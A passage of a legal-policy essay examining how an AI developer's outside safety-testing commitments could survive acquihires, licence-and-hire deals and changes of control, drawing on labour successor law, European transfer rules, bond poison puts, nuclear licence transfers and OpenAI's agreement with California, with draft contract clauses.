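| Nvidia and Poolside, August 2026 | $6 billion for a licence and $1 billion for new shares | 109 employees received job offers | The three founders and a company worth $12 billion before the investment |

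The Groq price is uncertain, since Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Google was also discussing a licence-and-hire deal of about $1.5 billion with Mechanize, which makes environments for training AI agents.

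Buyers can have ordinary reasons for this structure. Microsoft told the British regulator that it already had a chatbot and did not want Pi, its users or its trademark. In the United States, however, the FTC's top antitrust official said that such deals appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting, as Koenig reported in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026). Nvidia and Groq apparently did not notify the authorities in advance because of how they had structured their deal, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026). The Justice Department is investigating the deal. The FTC's chairman has said that no single rule determines when hiring a team becomes a reportable acquisition, according to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026). These inquiries concern competition, and there is no public evidence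 that any of the buyers wanted to escape a safety commitment.

### Why successor and affiliate clauses miss these deals

After Move 4, A still exists and holds the contract, so the rival is only a licensee that has hired some of A's staff, not a successor or an assign. Move 4, like Move 2, would normally not meet the test for the "de facto merger" exception in successor-liability law, although the senators use that term for these deals.

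An affiliate definition usually misses them too. Nvidia paid $1 billion for new shares in Poolside, which was worth $12 billion beforehand. That gave Nvidia about 7.7% of the company (1 ÷ 13), well below the 25% at which the draft affiliate definition for A presumes control. Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI would meet that threshold, but a buyer that wants only the team does not need a stake that large.

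The draft clause on asset sales covers some of these deals. If the rival's licence comes with a copy of the weights, the rival must first promise to test that model and any model derived from it. But the rival could license only the training software, as Nvidia did with Poolside, and have A's former researchers train a new model.

The new model may well matter more than the old one. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) argue that a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology is worth much less to other companies now that key employees work for Nvidia, because Groq will innovate more slowly. If they are right, a clause that covers only existing technology misses much of what the buyer paid for.

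### Successor employers in American labour law

Labour law has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because workers often keep the same jobs under a new employer that never agreed to the old employer's obligations.

In *NLRB v. Burns* (1972), the security company Burns replaced another firm, Wackenhut, as the contractor guarding an aircraft plant. Burns bought nothing from Wackenhut but hired 27 of its guards, who made up most of the 42 Burns used at the plant. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Burns had to bargain with the guards' union but did not have to honour the union's contract with Wackenhut, because Burns had never agreed to it. The Court reasoned that an investor might rescue a failing business only if it could change the working arrangements.

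*Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973) allowed more obligations to pass to the new employer. A soft-drink company had illegally dismissed a driver, and the National Labor Relations Board had ordered it to reinstate him with back pay. A buyer that knew about the order then acquired the business and continued it. The Supreme Court held that the Board could make the buyer reinstate the driver and share liability for the back pay. Because the buyer knew about the order, it could have paid less for the business or asked the seller to cover the cost.

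The fullest statement of the test comes from *Fall River Dyeing v. NLRB* (1987). A textile-finishing company closed, and a former officer and a customer's president set up a new company that bought its plant and equipment. The new company began operating about seven months after the old one had failed. When its first full shift was in place, 36 of the 55 workers came from the old company. The Court held that the new company had to bargain with the union. It looked for "substantial continuity" between the two businesses and considered whether:

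- the business was essentially the same;
- the employees did the same jobs, in the same conditions and under the same supervisors;
- the production process, products and customers were largely the same.

The Court considered these questions from the employees' point of view. For a safety commitment, the equivalent is the point of view of the people the model could harm. Whether anyone still tests the model matters far more to them than which company employs the researchers.

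The duty to bargain also depends on the make-up of the new employer's workforce. Suppose A has 200 researchers and 160 of them join the rival. If the rival puts them in a laboratory of their own, they make up all of that laboratory's staff. If it puts them in a department that then totals 400, they make up only 40%, and the rival would not be a successor for that department. A large developer could escape a duty modelled on *Burns* just by mixing the new team with its existing staff.

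A new employer can also avoid the duty by hiring few of the former employees. In *Howard Johnson v. Hotel Employees* (1974), a company that took over a restaurant and motor lodge hired only nine of the 53 former employees, and the Court did not require it to arbitrate under their old contract. A new employer may not reject workers because they belong to a union, but it has no general duty to hire them.

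### Transfers of undertakings in Europe

European law goes further by transferring the employment contracts themselves to the new employer. The EU's Acquired Rights Directive, adopted in 1977 and replaced by an updated version in 2001, does this when an "economic entity" changes hands and keeps its identity. The UK applies the same basic rule through its Transfer of Undertakings (Protection of Employment) Regulations 2006 (TUPE). An employee may refuse to transfer, but this normally ends the employment without compensation.

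The test for whether an entity has kept its identity comes from *Spijkers v Benedik* (1986), which concerned the sale of a Dutch slaughterhouse. The buyer took on all the employees except Mr Spijkers and one other. The European Court of Justice told national courts to weigh all the facts together, including:

1. the type of business;
2. whether buildings, equipment and other physical assets moved;
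3. the value of intangible assets, such as know-how, at the time;
4. whether most of the employees moved;
5. whether the customers moved;
6. how similar the activities were before and after;
7. how long any interruption lasted.

In *Süzen v Zehnacker* (1997), the court narrowed the rule. Mrs Süzen's employer dismissed her when the German school she cleaned changed contractors. The court held that doing the same cleaning was not enough for a transfer. The new contractor also had to take over significant assets or a major part of the workforce, "in terms of their numbers and skills". In a business that depends mainly on labour, a team can therefore be an economic entity without any equipment.

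*Süzen* gave new contractors a reason not to hire the old contractor's staff, since hiring them could transfer the whole workforce's employment contracts to the new contractor. The UK largely removed this incentive for outsourced services in 2006. TUPE now usually applies when a client replaces its contractor, even if the new contractor wants none of the old one's staff.

*Klarenberg v Ferrotron* (2009), a later case, is closer to AI research. A German company bought the rights to certain measuring products from another company, including software, patents and know-how, hired several of the seller's engineers, and merged them into its own departments. The court held that this could still be a transfer if the staff and assets kept their working connection and the buyer used them for a similar activity. Spreading A's researchers across the rival's departments would therefore be a weaker defence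 under European law than under *Burns*.

The three approaches would pass on different parts of A's testing promise:

| Approach | What the new employer owes workers | Equivalent duty for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| *Burns* and *Fall River* | Negotiations with their union | Negotiate with the outside body about testing |
| *Golden State* | A remedy for a known violation by the old employer | Run tests that A had wrongly skipped |
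| European directive and TUPE | Their existing contracts | Take over A's testing duty |

None of these labour rules would impose the duties in the last column, because they protect employees and their unions. Even if TUPE moved every researcher's contract to the rival, A's agreement with the outside body would stay with A.

### The UK decision on Microsoft and Inflection

In September 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority had to decide whether Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger it could review. British merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and it defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". The definition does not depend on which legal entity carries them out.

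Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", which a company can buy or hire separately on the market. Each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer, and no offer depended on how many others accepted. Hiring from a competitor, it argued, is a normal part of a free labour market. It had taken the licence so that the new employees could use their know-how without being sued. Inflection still owned and controlled its technology, and its former employees worked on Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot.

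The regulator rejected this argument. It found that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing it, so the team is at the core of the business. A team with the relevant know-how could count as an enterprise "even without further assets", and the licence strengthened the case that this one did. Microsoft had also gained more than it could have by recruiting the same number of people separately, since they arrived with established projects and ways of working and continued Inflection's work on consumer AI. This economic reality did not depend on how their old employment contracts had ended or how their new ones had begun.

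The regulator did not stop the deal, because it found no realistic prospect that the deal would substantially reduce competition. Its decision also did not make Microsoft responsible for anything Inflection had promised. But the decision is a careful official account of how an AI business can move without its company, and it shows that an authority can identify such a move afterwards. The regulator relied in part on internal documents that it could demand from both companies, whereas A's outside body would need a contractual right to demand them.

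### A definition of "the work" for Developer A

A contract can use the regulator's focus on activities and the seven-factor approach of *Spijkers*, but it needs firmer thresholds so that the parties can apply it before they sign a deal. "Evaluator" and "Covered Model" have the same meanings as in the earlier drafts.

> 1. The Work is A's programme for training and releasing frontier models. It consists of:
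>    (a) the weights of Covered Models and Derivatives;
>    (b) the code A uses to train and test them;
>    (c) the data A has collected or created for training, including human ratings;
>    (d) the Core Team, meaning everyone who, in the past year, led the training or safety of a Covered Model or spent most of their time on either.
> 2. A Derivative is a model trained from a Covered Model's weights, or deliberately trained on a Covered Model's outputs to reproduce its abilities.
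> 3. A company continues the Work if it obtains (a), (d), or both (b) and (c) through arrangements with A, and uses them to train or release frontier models.
> 4. A company obtains the Core Team if, within 12 months, it hires half of the team's members or most of its leaders.
> 5. A will not grant a licence, waive claims over hiring or make any similar arrangement that would let a company continue the Work, unless that company has first promised the Evaluator to perform this contract for:
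>    (a) every Derivative it trains or releases; and
>    (b) every frontier model it trains in the next three years with A's code or data or under the leadership of Core Team members.
> 6. Hiring counts only if A arranged or agreed to it. A copy that a company holds only to host or test a model for A does not count. No employee owes any duty under this clause.

The test of purpose in Clause 3 is its reference to frontier models, so a hospital that licensed A's code and data to build a small program for reading X-rays would not be continuing the Work.

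Clause 5 restricts A's own conduct, as the draft clause on asset sales does. This gives the Evaluator some leverage because licence-and-hire deals usually need the start-up's signature. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff only after Inflection had signed the waiver. If A is about to sign a similar waiver without the rival's promise, the Evaluator can ask a court to stop A.

In Move 4, the rival hires 80% of A's researchers, so it almost certainly gets the Core Team, whatever the licence covers. A cannot sign the deal until the rival has promised to test the models the team goes on to lead. A remains responsible for the model it still owns. The rival doesn't have to test unrelated models that its existing staff build without A's code, data or former leaders.

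Some real deals would be harder to classify. About 30 of Character.AI's 130 employees moved. That is less than a quarter of the staff but could be more than half of the people who trained its models. Nvidia licensed Poolside's model-building software, but the founders stayed. The result there would depend on whether the licence included training data and how many of the 109 employees belonged to the Core Team. A should therefore keep an up-to-date list of the Core Team and give it to the Evaluator in confidence.

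### Researchers' freedom to move

Microsoft's argument about the labour market is persuasive here. Researchers should be able to leave a developer they distrust, and California, where many of them work, voids most agreements that prevent employees from joining a competitor. An agreement between developers not to hire each other's staff would also normally violate American antitrust law.

The draft avoids these problems by restricting only A's deals. A group of OpenAI's employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021 without a licence or a hiring agreement from OpenAI. The draft would not cover a similar departure from A, even though the new company might continue much the same research. Closing this gap would mean imposing duties on people because of where they used to work.

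Some researchers could still lose out. A rival might hire just under half of the team, as employers had reason to do after *Süzen*, and leave out people who wanted to join, perhaps safety researchers first. Counting leaders separately reduces the incentive to stay under half, because a rival that wants A's know-how will usually want the people who direct the work.

### Retraining and distillation

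Developers often start a new model from random numbers rather than from an older model's weights. A definition based only on weights would treat the new model as unrelated to the older one, even if the same people trained both with the same code and data. The draft covers such a model for three years. A permanent duty would be hard to justify, since the rival will gradually replace the code and the researchers will learn new methods. The regulator's finding that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete supports a time limit, although three years is a judgement call.

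Distillation is harder to define. A developer asks an existing model many questions and trains a new one on the answers, so the new model gains some of the old one's abilities without anyone copying its weights. Clause 2 covers only deliberate distillation, because the internet now contains so much AI-written text that almost any new model learns something from older ones. The clause also does not bind an outsider that distils the model through A's public service, so A would have to rely on its terms of service.

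Proof is a problem in both cases because the Evaluator cannot see what the rival used. The rival's agreement should therefore require it to record where each frontier model's code and training data came from, and to let the Evaluator inspect the records.

### An unwilling new employer

The rival may already have its own testing programme and object to running a second one for a single team. If it refuses to sign, A must turn down the deal, which could cost A's investors a lot of money. Poolside, for example, plans to pass the $6 billion it receives from Nvidia to its investors by the end of 2027. Investors who stood to lose that much would press A to buy out the Evaluator's rights or break the contract.

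The rival could also hire the researchers one by one without any agreement with A. It would have no licence and might be sued over trade secrets, but it would owe the Evaluator nothing. A's investors would also receive nothing. The clause could make this outcome more likely. To reduce that risk, the Evaluator could agree to accept the rival's own tests if they are at least as strict as A's.

A legislature could require any developer that continues another's work, even one that has signed nothing, to negotiate with the existing evaluator before its first release and to explain publicly any test it drops. This would be a modest duty, like the one in *Burns*. Burns had not agreed to deal with the guards' union either, but a federal statute required it to bargain.

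## Change-of-control triggers and what bond contracts teach about them

The draft clauses for A mainly restrict the deals A may sign, so they can miss a buyer that purchases shares directly from A's shareholders. A change-of-control trigger covers that case because it is a contract term that attaches a set consequence to a change in who controls a company, whoever arranged the change. Bond investors have used these triggers widely since the late 1980s, so there is good evidence of how they work and how managers can misuse them.

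### The parts of a trigger

A trigger starts with an event that outsiders can identify, such as one holder passing a share threshold, a majority of the board changing within a set period, a merger, or a sale of substantially all the assets. Most contracts list several events, since a buyer could otherwise choose one that the drafter left out.

In a bond contract, a change of control usually leads to repayment. Other contracts may let the other party end the agreement or refuse consent to the change, or may only entitle it to notice. OpenAI's agreement with California's Attorney General entitles the Attorney General only to 21 days' notice of such a change.

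A cure period gives a party time to fix a problem before the consequence takes effect. For example, a borrower that misses an interest payment often has 30 days to pay. Cure periods matter less for change-of-control triggers in bonds, because a company can't easily undo a change of ownership. They suit safety commitments better, because a new owner can still sign a testing agreement after taking control.

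The party the trigger protects can waive it. A few banks can agree to a waiver within days, but thousands of scattered bondholders usually can't.

### The RJR Nabisco buyout

In October 1988, the chief executive of RJR Nabisco, which made Oreo cookies and Winston cigarettes, proposed a leveraged buyout, in which investors buy a company mostly with borrowed money that the company then owes. The investment firm KKR won the bidding with a $24 billion offer. RJR Nabisco was to take on about $19 billion of new debt, and its existing bonds lost their A ratings.

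The insurer MetLife, which held about $340 million of those bonds, sued together with a smaller insurer. The bond contracts' successor-obligor covenant allowed a merger if the new company was American and took on the debt, and the buyout complied. The bondholders' problem was that the business that owed them money now owed far more to others. A's outside body would be in a similar position after Move 1, the reverse triangular merger, if A's new owner did not want to pay for testing.

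In *Metropolitan Life Ins. Co. v. RJR Nabisco, Inc.* (1989), Judge Walker rejected MetLife's argument that RJR Nabisco had an unwritten duty not to destroy the quality of its bonds. The indentures, the contracts that governed the bonds, promised interest and repayment, and the company was still paying. He refused to "shoehorn into an indenture additional terms plaintiffs now wish had been included". He also held that executives' speeches about the company's financial strength could not add a term. A court would probably give the same answer to an outside body that relied on a developer's speeches about safety.

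MetLife's own files weakened its case against RJR Nabisco. In 1982, after the buyout of another company reduced the value of bonds MetLife held, a MetLife memo proposed closing the "loophole" with a covenant on changes in ownership. Lenders to private companies already used such covenants, but MetLife expected large public companies to resist them. Two of MetLife's investments in RJR Nabisco had also included limits on new debt, which MetLife gave up in the mid-1980s in return for other benefits. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access to its models may have even less bargaining power than MetLife had.

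In a later dispute between the same parties, the bondholders alleged a default, which RJR Nabisco denied. According to Judge Kearse, who heard the appeal, the trial court paused the cure periods (the time allowed to fix a default) until it had decided who was right. A similar order in A's case could let A keep releasing models throughout the lawsuit. A safety contract should therefore specify what A may do while the parties argue about whether control has changed.

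### Poison puts, proxy puts and dead hands

The covenant that MetLife lacked is now called a poison put. If control of the company changes, bondholders may sell their bonds back to it, usually at 101% of face value. An investor whose $100 bond fell to $93 on news of a buyout can then sell it back for $101.

Poison puts were rare before the RJR Nabisco buyout but became common soon after. *Poison Bonds* (Wang Renjie and Xia, 2023) reports that 2.6% of new corporate bonds had a poison put in 1986 and 32.1% did in 1989. The puts remained unusual in highly rated bonds until about 2005, but more than 60% of new highly rated bonds have had one since.

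Some debt contracts also treat the replacement of the board as a change of control. Lawyers call this a proxy put, after the proxy contest, in which some shareholders campaign to replace the directors. The contract calls the existing directors "continuing directors", and the debt falls due if they lose their majority. New directors count as continuing if the existing ones approve them, so the board can keep the debt from falling due by approving its rivals.

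A dead-hand proxy put removes that option, because directors who join the board through an actual or threatened proxy contest don't count as continuing, even if the old board approves them. Bloomberg BNA's *Dead Hand Proxy Puts Face Continued Scrutiny* (2015) explains that the board is then powerless unless the lenders grant a waiver.

Delaware's judges worry about these clauses because shareholders' main power over directors is to vote them out. A clause that makes removing them ruinously expensive protects the directors, who agree to it along with the company's managers. The lender also benefits, so neither side has much reason to defend the shareholders' interests.

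### Amylin, SandRidge and Healthways

Amylin, a drug company, had a proxy put in its bonds and a dead-hand version in its bank loan. In 2009, two investors each nominated five people for its 12-member board. If the existing directors lost their majority, Amylin might have had to repay $915 million at once, but it had about $817 million in cash and short-term investments. The directors were willing to approve the rival candidates for purposes of the bonds while campaigning against them. The bondholders' trustee objected that a board could not approve people it opposed.

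In *San Antonio Fire & Police Pension Fund v. Amylin Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2009), Judge Lamb held that the board could approve a candidate without recommending them, if it believed in good faith that the candidate's election would not materially harm the company or its shareholders. He did not decide whether Amylin's board had met this test. By then, the investors had cut their lists to five candidates in total, one too few to end the directors' majority.

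Lamb also found that the directors had not breached their duty of care, although the committee that approved the bonds had never discussed the clause. But he warned that a court might refuse to enforce a clause that stopped shareholders from ever replacing the board in a contested election. The banks agreed to waive their own trigger for a fee of 0.5% of the loan, payable if the election set it off. They later waived it at no cost, according to *Amylin Pharmaceuticals, Inc. Shareholder Litigation*, an account by the shareholders' lawyers, BLB&G.

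SandRidge, an oil and gas company, had a proxy put in $4.3 billion of its bonds. Its share price had fallen from about $68 in 2008 to less than $6 when a hedge fund tried to replace all seven directors. The board warned shareholders that replacing the directors could force the company to buy back its bonds. After a shareholder sued, the board said there was no danger of this because the bonds were trading above the buyback price, but it still didn't approve the fund's candidates.

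In *Gerald Kallick v. SandRidge Energy, Inc.* (2013), Strine held that a board may withhold approval of rival candidates only if they pose a specific and serious threat, for example because they lack integrity or have a plan that would endanger repayment of the company's creditors. The directors' belief that they would do a better job was not enough. Strine barred the directors from campaigning against the fund until they approved its candidates. One independent director testified that he had not known about the clause until the contest began.

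The Healthways case concerned a dead-hand put and the lender that had agreed to it. On 31 May 2012, shareholders of Healthways, a health services company, voted overwhelmingly to make every director stand for election each year, a proposal the board had opposed. Eight days later, the company signed a new loan agreement with SunTrust Bank. Unlike the previous agreement, it included a dead-hand put. A dissatisfied investor later won three of the 11 board seats. If dissatisfied investors had won three more seats within the clause's two-year window, the loan would have become repayable.

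The directors and SunTrust asked the court to dismiss the resulting lawsuit, arguing that nobody had triggered the clause. SunTrust added that it had only negotiated a loan. In *Pontiac General Employees Retirement System v. John W. Ballantine* (2014), Judge Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery let the claims proceed, without finding that anyone had broken the law. He reasoned that the clause was already discouraging challengers, since "a truly effective deterrent is never triggered". A lender may bargain hard, but it risks liability if it takes advantage of the directors' conflict of interest.

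Healthways settled and removed the clause without paying the lenders for it. When Laster approved the settlement in *Pontiac General Employees Retirement System v. John W. Ballantine* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2015), he complained that people had misread his earlier ruling. He said it concerned a dead-hand put adopted under threat of a proxy contest, not terms that protect lenders without affecting shareholders' votes. A trigger for safety commitments should likewise protect those commitments without affecting shareholders' votes.

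### Effects on takeovers and borrowing costs

*The effect of change-in-control covenants on takeovers* (Billett, Jiang and Lie, 2010) provides the best evidence on takeovers. It covers 407 leveraged buyouts of American companies between 1980 and 2006, with covenant information for 80 of the targets. When a buyout was announced, bonds without a change-of-control covenant lost 6.8% of their value on average, while bonds with one gained 2.3%. Companies with a covenant were also half as likely to become buyout targets, after adjusting for other differences. The effect on ordinary takeovers was weaker.

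Companies choose whether to include these covenants, so part of the difference may come from the kind of company that does. Still, having to repay old low-interest debt raises the total price for a buyer, which plausibly leads some buyers to give up.

Investors accept slightly lower interest in return for the protection. Crabbe studied 72 bonds issued in 1988 and 1989 and estimated that issuers saved 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a year. Wang Renjie and Xia found a smaller average saving in later data, 0.11 points, or $1.1 million a year on a $1 billion bond.

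They also found signs that managers use the covenants to protect themselves. Many companies have had a "poison pill", a plan that heavily dilutes a hostile buyer's stake, and investors have pressed them to drop it. The researchers compared companies where shareholder votes against the pill narrowly passed with those where they narrowly failed. When the vote narrowly passed, the probability that the company would issue a bond with a poison put in the following year rose from zero to 12.5%. Companies that replaced a pill with a poison put paid 0.33 percentage points more interest, so it is hard to argue that they did it to borrow cheaply.

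Research on dead-hand puts is more favourable. *Dead Hand Proxy Puts and Shareholder Value* (Griffith and Reisel, 2017) used three court cases as a natural experiment and found that shareholders did not react negatively to the clauses. *Dead Hand Proxy Puts and Hedge Fund Activism* (Griffith and Reisel, 2019) found that the clauses significantly reduced the cost of loans. The less favourable research studied different contracts, so both may be right, since a clause can make a loan cheaper at one company and protect poor managers at another.

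This research suggests that a costly trigger would deter some of A's potential buyers. None of it measured safety, however, so it does not show whether those buyers would be the careless ones.

### Consequences that suit an AI developer

Since money cannot replace testing, A's outside body needs a remedy other than repayment that either keeps the testing going or makes it expensive for the new owner to stop.

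| Consequence of a change of control | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses new releases until its new owner adopts the commitments | The outside body, through an injunction against A | Models already released stay in use |
| A repeats its tests on released models if the outside body asks | The outside body | The body needs the staff and money to check the results |
| A loses computing power for training | The cloud provider, without going to court | The provider loses income, so it may prefer to waive |
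| A loses its licence to use someone else's code or data | The licensor | A may not depend on the licence |

A pause on releases is probably the best default. Like the earlier drafts, it binds A itself, and it gives the new owner a growing reason to sign, because the owner loses sales each week it delays. But an owner that mainly wants A's models for internal use would lose little.

New tests can be worthwhile even if the weights are the same. A new owner may have dismissed the people who monitored misuse or given more of its staff access to the weights, so earlier findings about A's safeguards may no longer hold.

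Cutting off computing power is the harshest option. The contract should limit the cutoff to training, because if it affected models already in service, hospitals and other customers could suddenly lose systems they rely on.

A's loan agreement could also make the debt due early if a new owner refuses to adopt the testing contract. Banks have the money and lawyers to enforce such a term, but because they care about repayment rather than testing, they might waive it for a small fee, as at Amylin.

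### A draft trigger for Developer A

This draft uses the earlier affiliate definition. Control means holding 50% of the votes or profits, and it is presumed at 25% or when a party holds two of the four listed powers.

> 1. A Change of Control occurs when anyone comes to control A under the affiliate definition, or when one shareholder's employees or paid advisers fill at least half of A's board seats. The election of other new directors is not a Change of Control.
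> 2. A will notify the Evaluator within five days of learning that anyone has reached 15% of its votes or has agreed to acquire control.
> 3. After a Change of Control, A will not release any new Covered Model until the new controller has promised the Evaluator in writing to perform this contract for all Covered Models.
> 4. If the controller has not signed within 60 days:
>    (a) the Evaluator may require A to repeat its tests on any released Covered Model; and
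>    (b) A's cloud provider, which also signs this contract, will suspend A's training of new frontier models.
> 5. Clauses 3 and 4 do not apply if the controller signs before it takes control.
> 6. During a pause, A may still release an update that only corrects a safety or security fault.
> 7. If the parties disagree about whether a Change of Control has occurred, the pause continues until an arbitrator decides. The arbitrator must decide within 30 days.
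> 8. A waiver is valid only if a second body, named in this contract and with no financial ties to A or the controller, agrees to it and publishes its reasons.

Suppose a buyer acquires shares from A's existing investors, without any agreement with A.

| What the buyer has | Result |
|---|---|
| 51% of the votes | Change of Control |
| 30% of the votes | Presumed Change of Control, unless A shows that the buyer cannot direct its training, testing or releases |
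| 24.9% of the votes and no other rights | Notice to the Evaluator only |
| 24.9%, plus the power to withdraw a third of A's computers and to appoint its head of research | Presumed Change of Control |
| 24.9%, while an ally that votes with it has 26% | Change of Control, if the Evaluator can show that they act together |

The buyer with 24.9% of the votes and no other rights has stopped just short of the threshold, but it may still have a lot of influence. If shareholders with 60% of the votes take part in a meeting, the buyer casts 41.5% of the votes there (24.9 ÷ 60). If participation falls below 49.8%, it casts a majority. A drafter could therefore also presume control when one holder casts most of the votes at two meetings in a row.

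Lowering the threshold to 15% would catch this buyer, but also many ordinary investors. The notice in Clause 2 is a less burdensome precaution. The Evaluator learns about the buyer early and can ask A whether the buyer has acquired any of the four powers. If the buyer adds another 0.1% nine months later, the presumption applies from then on.

### Incumbents, safer buyers and friendly waivers

A's managers might welcome the trigger because it protects their jobs. They could claim to be defending safety while using the pause to deter any buyer that would replace them, much as Healthways' directors allegedly used their loan agreement. The draft reduces this risk because it gives A's board no power to approve or reject anyone. Any buyer, even one the managers oppose, can avoid the pause by signing. Shareholders can also replace every director with independent people without setting off the trigger.

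A should adopt the clause when nobody is bidding for the company. If A adopted it in the middle of a takeover fight, a court might see it as a defence against the bidder, and shareholders might sue the Evaluator as they sued SunTrust. The full board should discuss the clause and record its reasons. Lamb recommended that lawyers point out to boards any term that could affect shareholders' votes.

The trigger could also deter a buyer with better safety practices than A's. Such a buyer might run stricter tests of its own but refuse to let an outsider halt its releases. If it drops the deal, A might stay under careless managers or run out of money. The finding that covenants halved the chance of a buyout makes this a serious concern, although signing a testing agreement should burden most buyers less than repaying billions in debt. Clause 5 lets a willing buyer avoid any delay, and the Evaluator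 could accept equally strict tests, as in a licence-and-hire deal, but some good buyers would probably still refuse.

The opposite risk is that the Evaluator waives the trigger too readily. It may depend on A for funding or access, or may hope to work for the new owner. MetLife gave up its debt limits in exchange for something it wanted more. Banning waivers altogether would create the dead-hand problem, with nobody able to switch off a trigger that had become harmful. The second body in Clause 8 is a compromise, but A and the Evaluator could amend the contract to delete the clause. The second body should therefore sign the contract too, and any amendment to the trigger should require its consent.

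## Requiring a regulator's consent before control or a licence passes

A private change-of-control trigger depends on someone going to court to enforce it. A government can make enforcement easier by requiring a licence for an activity and forbidding anyone to transfer the licence, or control of its holder, without a regulator's consent. The buyer must then apply before the deal closes. If the regulator consents, the buyer owes it every duty in the licence directly. The regulator can also add conditions, and it has the most leverage just before closing, when both parties want an answer.

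### Nuclear plants

Section 184 of the U.S. Atomic Energy Act prohibits the transfer of a nuclear licence, "directly or indirectly, through transfer of control", unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) consents in writing. The NRC's rule for reactors, 10 CFR 50.80, repeats this wording. The word "indirectly" covers deals like Move 1, the reverse triangular merger, in which the same company keeps the licence but gets a new owner. Section 184 also covers involuntary transfers, such as a sale forced by creditors.

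The procedure has five steps:

1. The parties apply, and give as much information about the buyer's finances and technical ability as a first-time applicant would.
2. The NRC publishes a notice, and people with an interest in the plant can request a hearing.
3. NRC staff check that the buyer is qualified and that the transfer is lawful, including under the limits on foreign control.
4. If satisfied, they issue an order of consent. It typically requires proof of accident insurance before closing and lapses if the deal does not close within a year.
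5. The new holder takes over the licence with its existing conditions, and the NRC can fine it or revoke the licence if it breaks them.

Plant owners must also provide for the cost of decommissioning, which means dismantling the plant and cleaning up its radioactivity. Most pay into a trust they do not control, and the trust normally passes to the buyer with the plant.

The Palisades plant in Michigan has been through the procedure twice in recent years. In December 2020 its owner, Entergy, applied to transfer it to Holtec, a company that planned to dismantle it. NRC staff consented a year later, and the sale closed in June 2022, shortly after the reactor shut down. Holtec took over a decommissioning trust of roughly $550 million. Michigan's attorney general doubted that Holtec had enough money for the work, and in July 2022 the Commission granted a hearing on the company's finances. By then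 Holtec already owned the plant, because NRC staff can consent before a hearing.

Holtec later decided to restart the reactor instead. It needed a second consent to move operating authority from its decommissioning subsidiary to a new subsidiary, Palisades Energy, so the consent rule applied even to a reorganisation within one corporate group. Holtec applied in December 2023, and the NRC agreed in July 2025. The NRC reviewed Vistra's purchase of Energy Harbor's nuclear plants faster, in about five months in 2023.

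The decommissioning trust would be worth copying for AI. If A paid in advance for several years of outside testing, through a trust tied to the model, a new owner would save no money by cancelling the tests.

### Broadcasters and banks

Section 310(d) of the Communications Act applies a similar rule to radio and television licences. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) may approve a transfer only if it finds that the transfer serves "the public interest, convenience, and necessity". It may not consider whether another buyer would be better.

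The public-interest test gives the FCC a lot of discretion. In July 2025 it approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, the owner of CBS, about ten months after the companies applied. Skydance had promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias and to have no diversity programmes. Neither promise has much to do with the technical use of a broadcast licence. The FCC can also defeat a deal without refusing it. In February 2023 it sent Standard General's purchase of the broadcaster Tegna to an administrative judge for a hearing, and the parties abandoned the deal in May as their financing ran out.

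The Change in Bank Control Act sets out a lighter procedure for acquiring control of a bank. The buyer gives the regulator 60 days' notice and may go ahead unless the regulator objects within that period, which it can extend. The regulator can object only on grounds listed in the Act, such as the buyer's finances, competence or integrity. A company that wants to become a bank's parent normally needs the Federal Reserve's express approval instead.

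Regulators rarely refuse. The Fed told Senator Elizabeth Warren in 2018 that it had received 3,819 bank merger applications between 2006 and 2017, approved 3,316 and denied none. Applicants withdrew the other 503, or 13%. Some probably withdrew because they expected a refusal, and other buyers may never have applied. Still, a consent rule seems more likely to change the terms of a deal than to stop it.

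### OpenAI's agreement with California

In AI, the closest thing to a requirement for a regulator's consent is what happened in OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. OpenAI, Inc. is a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have asked a court to block the plan. Both agreed not to object, on conditions. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) described the conditions as concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" and that charitable assets serve their purpose.

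The memorandum signed by the California Attorney General's Office (2025) defines "OpenAI" as the nonprofit and its subsidiaries, and many of its clauses describe what the public benefit corporation (PBC) that runs the business will do. But the only parties to the memorandum are the nonprofit and the Attorney General. If the PBC ignored the clauses about it, the Attorney General's claim under the memorandum would be against the nonprofit, in the San Francisco Superior Court.

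The nonprofit controls the PBC through special shares called Class N stock, which let it appoint the PBC's directors. While it holds them, the PBC needs its written approval to:

- sell material assets or agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that in company charters usually includes a sale of the company;
- change its mission or its governance guidelines;
- issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, create other shares that carry votes on directors;
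- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder, "including by way of merger or otherwise".

The last phrase closes a known gap. A company can change its charter without a direct vote on the amendment by merging with a shell company whose charter has different terms. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that similar wording gave preferred shareholders a vote on a merger that would have removed their rights.

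These protections last only "so long as" the nonprofit holds the Class N stock, and under the memorandum the nonprofit's board decides whether to give up that stock. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, reports that nine of that board's 11 members also sit on the PBC's board. Mostly the same people would therefore negotiate a sale for the PBC and decide whether the nonprofit should consent to it.

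Other clauses protect the nonprofit's safety committee. The PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests, on safety and security matters. The same rule covers decisions of the committee "or any successor committee", so the nonprofit cannot escape it by replacing the committee. The committee also oversees the nonprofit's "controlled affiliates", but the memorandum does not define control. A separate contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must give the committee an effective right to approve the PBC's safety decisions. The Attorney General receives a copy of that contract and any material amendment, and the nonprofit must notify him before materially changing the committee's authority.

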